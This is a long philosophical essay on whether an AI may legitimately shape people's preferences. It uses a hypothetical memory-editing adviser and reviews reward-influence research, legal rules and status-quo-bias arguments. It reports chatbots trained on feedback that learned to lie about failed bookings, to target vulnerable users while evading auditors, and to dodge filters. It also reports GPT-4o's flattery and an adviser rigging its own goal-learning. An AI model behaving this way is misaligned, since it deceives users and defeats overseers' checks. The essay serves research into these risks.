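Carroll and colleagues identify four things a definition of manipulation might depend on (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and explain how one might measure each in an AI system. They do not propose a single definition.

A system has an influence incentive if changing people's preferences can be part of its best strategy for earning reward in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of what affects what and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through people's attitudes. An adviser whose training rewards approval has this incentive, because its conversations affect attitudes and attitudes affect approval. The incentive is stronger if the system plans over a long period, because a recommender can't addict a user in a single step but might if it plans over many.

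A system can have such an incentive without acting on it, perhaps because it had too little training to discover the strategy. The paper therefore treats intent separately. It says a system intends to influence people if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require consciousness. One of the tests it reviews, which co-author Hal Ashton based on ideas from criminal law, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe the result, it foresaw that its action would cause the result, and the result benefits it. A three-year schedule that begins with the easiest cases would be good evidence of all four.

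They see difficulties both in requiring intent and in dropping it. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent, and outsiders often cannot read a system's model of the world. But a definition that doesn't require intent would include accidents. A system trying out actions at random during training might once do something covert and harmful that happened to be rewarded, and "manipulation" seems too strong a word for that. They also report the philosopher Marcia Baron's middle position on human manipulators. On her view, a manipulator must be pursuing some aim and be reckless about the means, but need not realise that he is manipulating anyone.

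Engineered habituation could also arise without any system planning it. Suppose a company retrains its adviser every month and keeps whichever version wins the most approval. Over three years it might arrive at the same stories in the same order, even though no version planned more than one conversation ahead. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining can push recommenders towards long-term strategies in this way. Intent matters a great deal for assigning blame but much less for judging how informative the approval is, because an unplanned schedule that would have won people over regardless makes their approval just as uninformative as a planned one.

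According to the paper, covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, and influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. This division works badly for the published schedule. Suppose Marta reads the plan and objects to it, keeps using the adviser because her clinic does, and finds two years later that she no longer minds memory editing. She counts as coerced because she never assented. But the paper also reports a definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and nobody did that to her. Slow influence that people know about and don't want seems to need its own category.

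Harm is the hardest of the four to apply, because it requires a view about which changes are bad for people. Some influences that work through inertia, such as making organ donation the default, may do more good than harm. Measuring harm also requires comparing how people changed with how they would have changed without the system, which has its own problems.

### What current rules forbid

The main legal rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, it has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on interpreting the Act's prohibitions two days later. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, says the guidelines break each ban into conditions that must all hold. In summary, the conditions for Article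 5(1)(a) are:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the wording that Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
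- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the phrase "the aim or the effect" seems not to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate. It also says the ban targets AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing, which is close to the hidden-influence theory.

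The secret schedule might meet the first three conditions, at least for patients who accept the default without thinking. The fourth would be much harder to meet, because the adviser is assumed to conceal no known risk, and a regulator would have to argue that losing a painful memory is itself a significant harm. The published schedule would very probably be lawful under this article, because its methods are neither subliminal nor deceptive and a patient who has read the plan can make an informed decision. The Act's preamble also protects lawful medical treatment to which patients explicitly consent, although a default that applies unless they decline is hardly explicit consent. Another gap is that the article deals with harmful decisions, whereas the adviser mainly wants people to tell a survey that they approve, which harms nobody directly.

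Anthropic has stricter rules for its own model, Claude, set out in a document it announced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). That document, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may use evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It may not use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases", or create false impressions through selective emphasis. It should also be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that its nudges could affect a whole society.

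Under a rule of thumb in the constitution, it is a red flag for manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. The published schedule passes the first half, since the adviser has told everyone about it. Whether it passes the second half depends on when she finds out, because a woman who would have been furious at the start may be grateful three years later. However, the ban on exploiting biases has no exception for influence that Claude discloses. A default that relies on inertia exploits the same weakness whether or not the adviser has announced it, so even the published schedule appears to break Anthropic's rules. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that when businesses use Claude to make health recommendations, Anthropic's usage policy also requires that a qualified person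 be able to review them and that the patient know AI played a part. Neither requirement would oblige the business to tell her about a schedule.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, said that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted psychological manipulation and selective emphasis as steering. An adviser that campaigns for its own proposal has such an agenda, whether or not it says so. The case is less clear if a health ministry chose the goal and the adviser only carried it out. OpenAI has separately promised not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation, but whether that covers a truthful public campaign depends on what counts as manipulation.

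In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists model capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The addition covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. A system able to raise approval in a country from 20 to 60 per cent might well have that capability. But the framework does not set rules for how a model should treat a patient, and publishing one schedule does not make the model that runs it any less capable.

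A slow, truthful and openly announced schedule would therefore probably be legal in Europe but break the rules Anthropic and OpenAI have written for their own models. The companies can change those rules much more easily than they could change a law. Anthropic also admits that Claude does not always behave as the constitution intends.

### Upbringing, education and changes people welcome

Parents and schools shape children's values for years without asking the children. If a lack of control makes acceptance void, hardly anyone's acceptance of their own values is valid. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose and regard it as their duty. Aristotle thought moral education should train desire through habit, democracies try to raise tolerant citizens, and health agencies try to make people want to stop smoking. Ammann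 acknowledges that her account is provisional here and would like to test it on parenting and education.

Part of an answer is that a small child has not yet developed the ability to direct changes in her values. A good upbringing gives her that ability, and one can judge parents partly by whether she can later question what they taught her. The memory adviser deals mostly with adults, who already have the ability, and its schedule works better the less they use it. Adults can also ask someone to influence them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. She gives up some control over the details but chooses the aim herself.

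Accepting that some ordinary influences are illegitimate also helps the view. One of Ammann's readers remarked that leaders have stirred up nationalism for their own ends, and that employers may have taught people to value career success beyond the money and enjoyment it brings. Ammann agreed. Defenders of the view can claim that whoever instilled a value may not cite it as independent support, while accepting that people who hold the value need not give it up. For example, if a state teaches patriotism in every classroom for twelve years, the patriotism of its school leavers is weak evidence of the state's merits.

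The other main objection is that a change can fail the standard and still be welcome. Another reader compared such a change to crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway and impossible to turn back. A person might still want to cross, and a wiser version of her might agree. A grieving man might want someone to commit him to a treatment he knows he would otherwise abandon in the second week. This reader concluded that legitimacy depends only on the process, while acceptability also depends on what the person thinks.

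Ammann conceded that the argument is somewhat persuasive, and that people can benefit from binding themselves to see a change through. But she was reluctant to rely on the wiser version, because there may be several wiser versions who disagree, and even if there is only one, nobody knows what it would accept. She also admitted that her standard would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for each person. She would accept that loss because she thinks abandoning legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

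Her reply is stronger for an AI proposer than for the man on the bridge. He chose the bridge himself, and he would suffer most if he was wrong. When an AI decides that people would welcome a change they cannot stop, it relies on its own estimate of what they would want if they were wiser, and a mistake in that estimate would affect millions. Her reply doesn't show that every such change is bad, but it gives a reason not to let the AI that proposes the changes decide which ones are exceptions.

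### Judging the adviser by the norms of its role

Both Ammann's standard and the theories of manipulation require someone to examine what happened between the adviser and each patient. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest judging an AI by the norms of its role instead. They argue that an AI cannot simply aim to satisfy people's preferences, because preferences change. Predicting what people would want if they knew more helps while they are still learning what they want, but not when their values really change, since the new values need not be better informed than the old ones. An AI that aims to satisfy current preferences may also find them easier to alter than to satisfy. The paper cites Ammann's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate change, but adds that it is not obvious how to draw it.

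They propose that a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits its uncertainty about what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and does not pretend to know which option is best. It lets her values grow through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting her. The people a system affects should negotiate norms for each role that none of them could reasonably reject.

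For the memory adviser, those people would include patients, clinicians, the bereaved, and relatives like the sister who is now alone with her memory of the funeral. They might agree that a health adviser may answer any question about memory editing and raise it with patients it could help, but may not campaign for a procedure it proposed itself, and that only a public body may set the default in grief clinics. The adviser's schedule would break these norms whether it was secret or published. Nobody would have to decide whether memory editing is good, or which theory of manipulation is right, to reach that conclusion.

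The proposal also explains why people tolerate more from a teacher than from a salesman who uses the same methods. A teacher's role includes forming attitudes, within limits that parents and the public can dispute. A health adviser's role might include encouraging people to stop smoking, but few people have agreed that it includes getting them used to the adviser's own ideas.

But agreement is difficult to obtain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that people will agree more easily on norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and where people cannot negotiate in practice, an AI could follow the norms they *would* agree on. If the adviser is the one working out what people would agree on, the problem of the simulated Marta returns, because an adviser that slightly overestimates how agreeable the public is would arrive at slightly too generous a set of norms. Real negotiations could also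 go wrong, because after three years of stories the public might happily agree that health advisers should promote new treatments this way. People could guard against that by settling the norms before the first story appears and wording them broadly enough to cover proposals nobody has thought of yet.

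## The view that AI influence should be measured against life without the AI

Even if people agreed on good norms for the memory adviser, its developer could unintentionally train it to break them. If training rewards approval, the adviser has an incentive to influence people, and it may run an influence campaign that nobody asked for.

A third view of acceptance starts from this problem. It holds that the AI's proposals should be judged by the preferences people would have developed if the AI had not acted (the no-AI baseline), instead of the preferences the AI helped to produce.

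### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the usual model, the AI's actions change the state of the world and a fixed function scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scoring function change as well. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

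- S, the possible states of the world, such as whether grief clinics edit memories by default;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of a person, each written θ, which cover whatever affects her judgements, including beliefs and moods;
- A, the AI's possible actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

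An action can change θ as well as s, so the AI can raise its score by changing either the world or the person to make the two fit better. A person can also score steps that she would live through with different preferences. For example, Marta can give a low score today to a future in which she is glad to have lost a memory. The total therefore depends on which of her preferences the AI uses to score each step.

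In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them to him he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it later stops he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob gives −100 to any step in which the AI shows him conspiracies, even a step in which he would enjoy them. The converted Bob gives +100. Suppose also that natural Bob gives 10 to each step in which the AI leaves him alone. An AI that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, faces these totals:

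| Horizon | Show conspiracies at every step | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| One step | −100 | 10 |
| Two steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| Three steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Bob hates the first step because he still has his original preferences, but the AI gains 100 at every step after that. The AI does best to leave him alone if there are only one or two steps and to convert him if there are three or more, and the advantage of converting him grows with each further step. This holds for any score for leaving him alone that is above 0 and below 33. Recommender systems that companies train for long-term engagement have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

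Suppose the AI has only one step, but Bob gives his score afterwards. If the AI leaves him alone, natural Bob awards 10. If it shows him conspiracies, converted Bob awards 100. Final approval favours influence even at one step, because Bob's preferences have already changed when he gives the score. The memory adviser's second survey has this form. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them, is similar, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

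They also prove a more general result about real-time reward, for cases with no chance events and two possible cognitive states, where the person cannot change back. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average after changing the person than it could without doing so, then over a long enough horizon every best policy changes her, because the loss happens once while the gain continues. For example, if a schedule of stories loses the memory adviser 180 points of approval and then brings in 40 extra points a month, the total gain outweighs the loss in the fifth month. An adviser that planned only one month ahead would have no reason to run the schedule.

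But developers can't remove the problem simply by making a system short-sighted. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will use misleading headlines, even though they lose readers' trust later. A longer horizon may prevent this, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons, but it also brings back the risk of addiction.

### Influence by accident and influence that pays

An AI can also change people when the change doesn't serve its objective. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann imagines an assistant that performs better because it has narrowed its user's tastes to burgers and fries. Micah Carroll, the first author of the 2024 paper, replied in a comment that such discussions need to distinguish accidental influence from incentivized influence. Influence is accidental when, for instance, a recommender picks whatever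 each person is most likely to click on now, and everyone's tastes happen to grow more alike. It is incentivized when training leads a system to change people because the change serves its objective.

Carroll was more worried about incentivized influence, and doubted that it would always make people more predictable. If people with certain tastes give high scores to almost anything, a system could gain by moving others towards those tastes, even if they became less predictable. He also thought the problem would remain even if a company cared only about its users. The company would still have to specify which changes in values are legitimate, and a system trained on an imperfect specification would tend to exploit its mistakes.

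Ammann largely agreed, but replied that whether influence is accidental depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimizer. Even if a recommender plans nothing, an economy that keeps the most profitable recommenders steers people effectively.

The memory adviser might get patients used to memory editing by accident, because they ask about it and so it comes up often. Or training might have reinforced early mentions because they raise later approval. Comparing patients with the no-AI baseline would detect both kinds of influence. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a policy influences people if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through, compared with a policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy for it influences people. This definition is deliberately broad, and would even cover a system rewarded only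 for acting at random, if its random acts happened to change people.

### Simulated viewers and simulated patients

Researchers first tested this baseline on recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated viewers whose tastes, represented as points on a circle, drifted towards whatever the feed made convenient. Viewers with certain tastes chose more consistently, so a feed could increase engagement by shifting people towards those tastes.

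Their ideal baseline was a viewer who could see all the available content and had full control over how her tastes developed. Since nobody can collect data on such a viewer, they used a feed of random items. They then compared a myopic recommender, which looked one step ahead, with two trained for long-term engagement. One of those two was also penalized for showing items that viewers would not have liked with their starting tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed on the random feed.

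| Whose tastes score the items | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Viewers' starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes on the random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best when judged by the viewers it has changed. By the other two standards, the items it showed had negative value. The penalty improved those two scores, which isn't surprising because the researchers trained the third recommender on them. The more informative result is that engagement was 30 per cent lower than for the long-term recommender without the penalty. A company that depends on engagement would need to want the protection very much to accept that loss. The researchers also chose a setting that would reward manipulation, so the result is evidence that the incentive can produce the behaviour, but not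 much evidence of how often real feeds do the same.

Outside a simulation, nobody can observe tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second model using only records of what the simulated viewers had been shown and what they chose. It predicted fairly well how tastes would develop on the random feed. A penalized recommender trained on this model scored a total of 15.5 on the three measures, compared with 16.1 for the one trained on the simulated viewers. But this method requires knowing how people's choices reflect their tastes, which would be harder to establish for real people.

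Any such estimate also depends on how people's preferences change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that models of this change should be based on psychology. They built one for the mere exposure effect, one for operant conditioning (learning from reward and punishment) and one for hedonic adaptation (the fading of a pleasure as people get used to it). The three behaved differently in simulations. The choice of model could matter a great deal for the memory adviser. If liking grows with each encounter, even a random feed that occasionally mentions memory editing will raise approval, so the baseline will already include some habituation. If enthusiasm fades with familiarity, the same feed might lower approval.

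Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested chatbots instead of feeds. They took a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had it talk to users played by other language models. They then repeatedly retrained it on which of its replies got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. There were four settings:

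- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for violence, theft or drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
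- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and it also appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and gave them that encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. An auditor who read conversations at random would find nothing wrong in about 98 out of 100, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

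The remedies the researchers tried worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, although they warn that this reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. If it does, an adviser trained on approval might come to treat its campaign as good for everyone. On Noggle's theory, that sincerity could mean the adviser isn't manipulating people.

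These experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but weaker evidence about engineered habituation. Only the third setting resembles engineered habituation, because a person tries something, enjoys it and then rates the chatbot more highly. The researchers call that setting unrealistic because they made the harmful choice turn out pleasantly. The experiments involved no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful, so they did not confirm that a longer horizon brings more influence.

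Something similar has since happened with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode shows that the risk in training on user feedback extends beyond simulations, but flattering people is still far from changing what they want over several years.

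### The preferences people would have had

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give an AI. The objectives differ mainly in whose preferences they use to score each step.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Best policy for natural Bob over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His at that step | Convert him |
| Final reward | His at the end | Convert him |
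| Initial reward | His at the start | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | His at that step, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer's choice |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the AI | Leave him alone |
| Constrained reward | His at that step, provided that his preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Leave him alone |
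| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every self he could become, each with a veto | Leave him alone |

The natural-shifts reward applies the no-AI baseline most directly. At each step t, the AI's reward is the sum, over every cognitive state θ, of P(θ_t = θ | the AI does nothing) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). This evaluates each action by the preferences the person would probably have had at that step if the AI had done nothing.

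Suppose that 30 people in 100 would have approved of memory editing after three years without the adviser. Suppose also that each person who approves scores the default in grief clinics at +1, and everyone else scores it at −1. The default then gets 60 − 40 = +20 in the second survey. Its natural-shifts score is 30 − 70 = −40, however many people the adviser has won over.

Initial reward looks simpler and safer, because an AI gains nothing by changing a person's preferences if the new ones don't affect its score. But it can lock people into their initial preferences. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep him that way and pull him back if he began to lose interest. Similarly, if a man started therapy convinced that his unhealthy habits of thought were sound, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise soon have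 questioned them.

Initial reward can also lead an AI to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and rate every further step −10. An AI that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

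Natural-shifts reward avoids lock-in because its baseline changes as people's preferences would have changed without the AI. It still fails in Derek's case. He would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the preferences he would have had also favour making him a miserable poet. It can also fail with misleading headlines, because it keeps scoring them as a trusting reader would, even after they have destroyed the reader's trust. Carroll claimed in a comment on Ammann's post that this baseline at least guarantees that an AI's effects are not arbitrarily bad. That is true only by the standards the person would have had without the AI, and Derek would disagree once he had become a poet.

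Constrained reward would protect Derek, because it forbids the AI from changing how his preferences develop. But in most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. If a patient asked the memory adviser whether the procedure affects other memories, a truthful answer might change her mind, which might break the constraint.

Unambiguous desirability permits some influence. A policy passes if, for every cognitive state θ that some policy could produce, the expected total of R_θ under the policy is at least as high as it would be if the AI did nothing. Under the full objective, ParetoUD, the AI then chooses a passing policy that no other passing policy could improve on for one self without being worse for another. A child who cannot read and the reader she could become might both prefer lessons to no lessons, so a reading tutor could pass. But natural Bob and the converted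 Bob want opposite things, so only doing nothing passes. Kanwal and Tran expect that doing nothing would often be the only passing policy in real cases.

The test also gets harder to pass as AI systems become better at changing people, because it gives a veto to every self that the AI could produce. If an adviser could turn Marta into someone who hated all medicine, that version of her could block a painkiller.

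Neither of the two remaining objectives solves the problem. Myopic reward allows misleading headlines and gives up whatever an AI could achieve by planning. Privileged reward, which Carroll and colleagues say includes CEV, works well if the developer picks the right self, but that choice was the original difficulty.

They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influence that people would object to or forbids too much, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose preferences change.

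Another of their examples suggests that refining the formula would not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores nudges at +100 and wishes the AI would nudge her whenever she is tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the structure and the scores can do both.

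One could object that the model leaves out things that matter, such as Bob's interest in believing true things. Carroll and colleagues reply that developers would find it very hard to get all such information from people and express it as scores. The difference between the two cases seems to involve a judgement about conspiracy theories and exercise themselves.

### Learning that the learner cannot rig

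*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Armstrong and colleagues, makes a related proposal for AI systems that act while still learning their goal, and so might affect what they learn. It defines two properties that protect against this. A learning process is unriggable if the AI cannot change, on average, which goal it ends up with. The process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends on facts that the AI's actions can reveal but not alter.

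Suppose the memory adviser must learn whether to promote memory editing or leave it alone, and considers the two equally likely. It can earn a reward of 10 if it learns that it should promote memory editing, which it is good at, but only 2 if it learns that it should leave the subject alone. Its expected reward is therefore 6. Now suppose it can give up 1 unit of reward to guarantee that the answer is "promote". It does so, because it then earns 9 for certain. Yet this choice is worse by either goal, scoring 9 instead of 10 if the goal is to promote memory editing and 1 instead of 2 if the goal is to leave it alone. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an AI that can rig its learning process may choose this kind of certain loss.

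Making the process unriggable isn't quite enough. Suppose an ethics panel will decide the question by a vote that is equally likely to go either way, and the adviser can secretly swap the labels on the ballots. The odds stay at one half after a swap, so the process counts as unriggable, but the adviser would then do the opposite of what the panel decided. The paper gives complete inversion as an example of how an unriggable process can still go wrong if it is open to influence.

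An uninfluenceable process would rule this out, for instance by tying the goal to what the panel believed before the adviser acted. But developers then have to settle a great deal in advance. If a system is to learn by "asking a parent", they must define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the system cannot satisfy the definitions in some unintended way.

New options add another difficulty, because people may have no earlier opinion to measure against. Most people had no settled opinion of memory editing before the adviser raised it. A developer could tie the adviser's goal to what people would have concluded without the adviser. The adviser cannot alter that conclusion, but someone has to define what "without the adviser" means.

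### Which world without AI

A developer could interpret "life without the AI" in several ways. The adviser might exist but never mention memory editing, the clinics might have no adviser, or nobody might have invented AI advisers at all. These could give quite different baselines. If the adviser kept quiet, for example, patients might ask another company's AI. Carroll and colleagues assume that some action counts as doing nothing, but admit that it is difficult to identify in practice. In their main example, doing nothing means serving ordinary news, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They recommend more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

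The problem gets worse when many systems push in the same direction. Suppose five companies' advisers all tell the same stories and approval reaches 60%. Removing any one adviser would have lowered that to 58%, and removing all five would have lowered it to 30%. Each company can truthfully report that its adviser raised approval by only 2 percentage points, although together the advisers raised it by 30. A regulator could compare current approval with what it would be without any of the five, but would then have to predict the views of a society that has not existed for years. People who grew up with AI advisers may have no preferences that developed without them.

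The other main objection is that the baseline rules out good changes as well as bad ones. People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change in ways they could not manage alone. Carroll conceded in his comment that natural-shifts reward might prevent beneficial and legitimate changes that would not have happened without the AI. The baseline can also be a poor standard. The 30 people who would have approved without the adviser might have done so because of a drug company's advertisements, and some of the other 70 might be confusing memory editing with lobotomy. If the adviser corrected that mistake, their new opinions would not count under this baseline.

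Defenders of the baseline can use it only to decide which systems to investigate. In their work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues treat natural shifts as one example of a change that is probably safe. They want designers to flag and investigate a system that moves people far from the safe changes, without assuming that it has done harm. This test would flag the memory adviser's 30 extra approvals, but it would not show how many of those people had learned something.

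Kanwal and Tran would go further and accept that AI will influence what people want, which they regard as neither bad in itself nor avoidable. They propose that an AI should pursue people's well-being within set limits. One limit is on how dissatisfied a person would be with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. A schedule that won her over completely would stay well within that limit, for the same reason that final reward favours converting Bob. Other limits would have to stop it, such as one on how far an AI may shift someone's preferences. But preferences also shift without AI, so whoever enforces that limit would need to estimate how far they would have moved anyway.

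## The view that no acceptance is free of exposure, so the proposal itself must be judged

Even people who would have approved of memory editing without the adviser got their opinions from somewhere. Defenders of a fourth view of acceptance conclude that nobody can separate approvals that were influenced from those that weren't. They would judge the proposal by whether it is good for the people who would live with it.

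They argue that somebody has to arrange people's options, whatever that person intends, and that people cannot judge some options until they have lived with them. They conclude that a rule against getting people used to new things favours whatever people are already used to.

### Somebody has to set the default

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) that nobody can avoid what they later called choice architecture, the way options are laid out. Their example is a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could start with the food she thinks is best for them, pick the order at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. She might prefer to give them what they would choose on their own, but if their choices depend on the order, there may be nothing they would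 choose independently of it.

A grief clinic is in the same position, because it must decide what happens to a patient who leaves the form blank. It could require everyone to tick yes or no, but Sunstein and Thaler point out that some people would find a forced choice coercive, and that it also affects what people choose. When employers required staff to decide whether to join a pension plan, more joined than when they had to fill in a form to join, but fewer than when enrolment was automatic.

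Even asking people for their opinion can influence it. Sunstein and Thaler cite a study of how much people would pay for safer motor vehicles. The researchers first asked some people about paying £25 and others about paying £75, hoping that the starting figure would make little difference. For a cut of 4 in 100,000 in the yearly risk of death, the £25 group would pay at most £149, while the £75 group would pay at least £232. If opinions about memory editing are equally unformed, the 20 per cent approval in the first survey may partly reflect how the question was asked.

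### Options people have to live with first

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience supports the second step. In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Dracula invites someone to become a vampire. That person can tour castles and talk to vampires, who are charming and recommend it, but can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn in no other way and changes what matters to her. Having a child, joining the military and emigrating can all be transformative.

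Testimony helps less here than one might expect, because it comes from people who have already changed. Paul suggests that Dracula's kiss may twist vampires' desires. Similarly, when former patients recommend memory editing, a woman considering it cannot easily tell whether they have found a benefit or stopped noticing a loss.

Paul's argument applies equally to refusing. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she argues that how one imagines parenthood is not a rational basis for having a child or for remaining childless. Many of the 80 people who withheld approval in the first survey were presumably relying on their imagination too.

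How much this matters depends on how unfamiliar the option is. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that people can often estimate how much they would like a new experience because it resembles ones they have had. Most adults have felt a grief fade, which probably tells them a fair amount about having a memory dulled but much less about losing it altogether.

People can also change in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee together transforms nobody, but such steps can lead to something that does. Courtship resembles staged exposure in this way, although usually neither person has planned the whole sequence.

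If people need some familiarity with memory editing to judge it, then forbidding anyone to provide it more or less settles the question against memory editing. People's horror of the procedure also comes from exposure, because they have lived in a world where everyone keeps their memories. A short trial would be a fair compromise where it is possible, and some cities have tried out unpopular policies before voting on them. Paul notes that people can try an experience that is easy to undo. A drug that dulled a memory for a week would allow such a trial, but deleting the memory would not.

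### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to check whether people are rejecting a change only because it is a change. They define status quo bias as wrongly preferring an option because it keeps things as they are. If someone thinks that increasing a certain quantity would make things worse, they ask her whether decreasing it would also make things worse. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias. Most quantities can take many values, and few of those are better than the values on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

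In their own example, many people expect bad results from a safe method of raising everyone's intelligence, but very few would want to lower it.

For memory editing, the quantity could be how much a bad memory still hurts ten years later. Suppose Marta objects to a treatment that would halve the pain, and objects even more to one that would double it. She has a reason in each case: less pain might weaken her tie to the dead, and more would ruin her sleep. But these reasons do not explain why the two costs should balance at exactly the level of pain people happen to have now. Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of explanation, which Marta could adapt:

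- **Evolution** may have set the level correctly, since lasting pain teaches people to avoid danger. But evolution favours reproduction over happiness, and reliving her husband's death every night does not protect a widow from anything.
- **Transition costs** may outweigh the benefits. Courts, for example, rely on what victims remember. Bostrom and Ord reply that such costs come once, while the benefits of an improvement last.
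- **Risk** may justify leaving things alone if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Uncertainty alone does not, because the results could also be better than anyone expects.
- **Identity** may be at stake, because a large enough change might replace the patient with a different person instead of benefiting her. But children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

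Marta could also pass the test by accepting the opposite change. If she thinks doctors prescribe sedatives too freely after funerals, and that grief should hurt somewhat more than it does now, she isn't simply defending the status quo. Bostrom and Ord say much the same about Michael Sandel, a critic of genetic enhancement who seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

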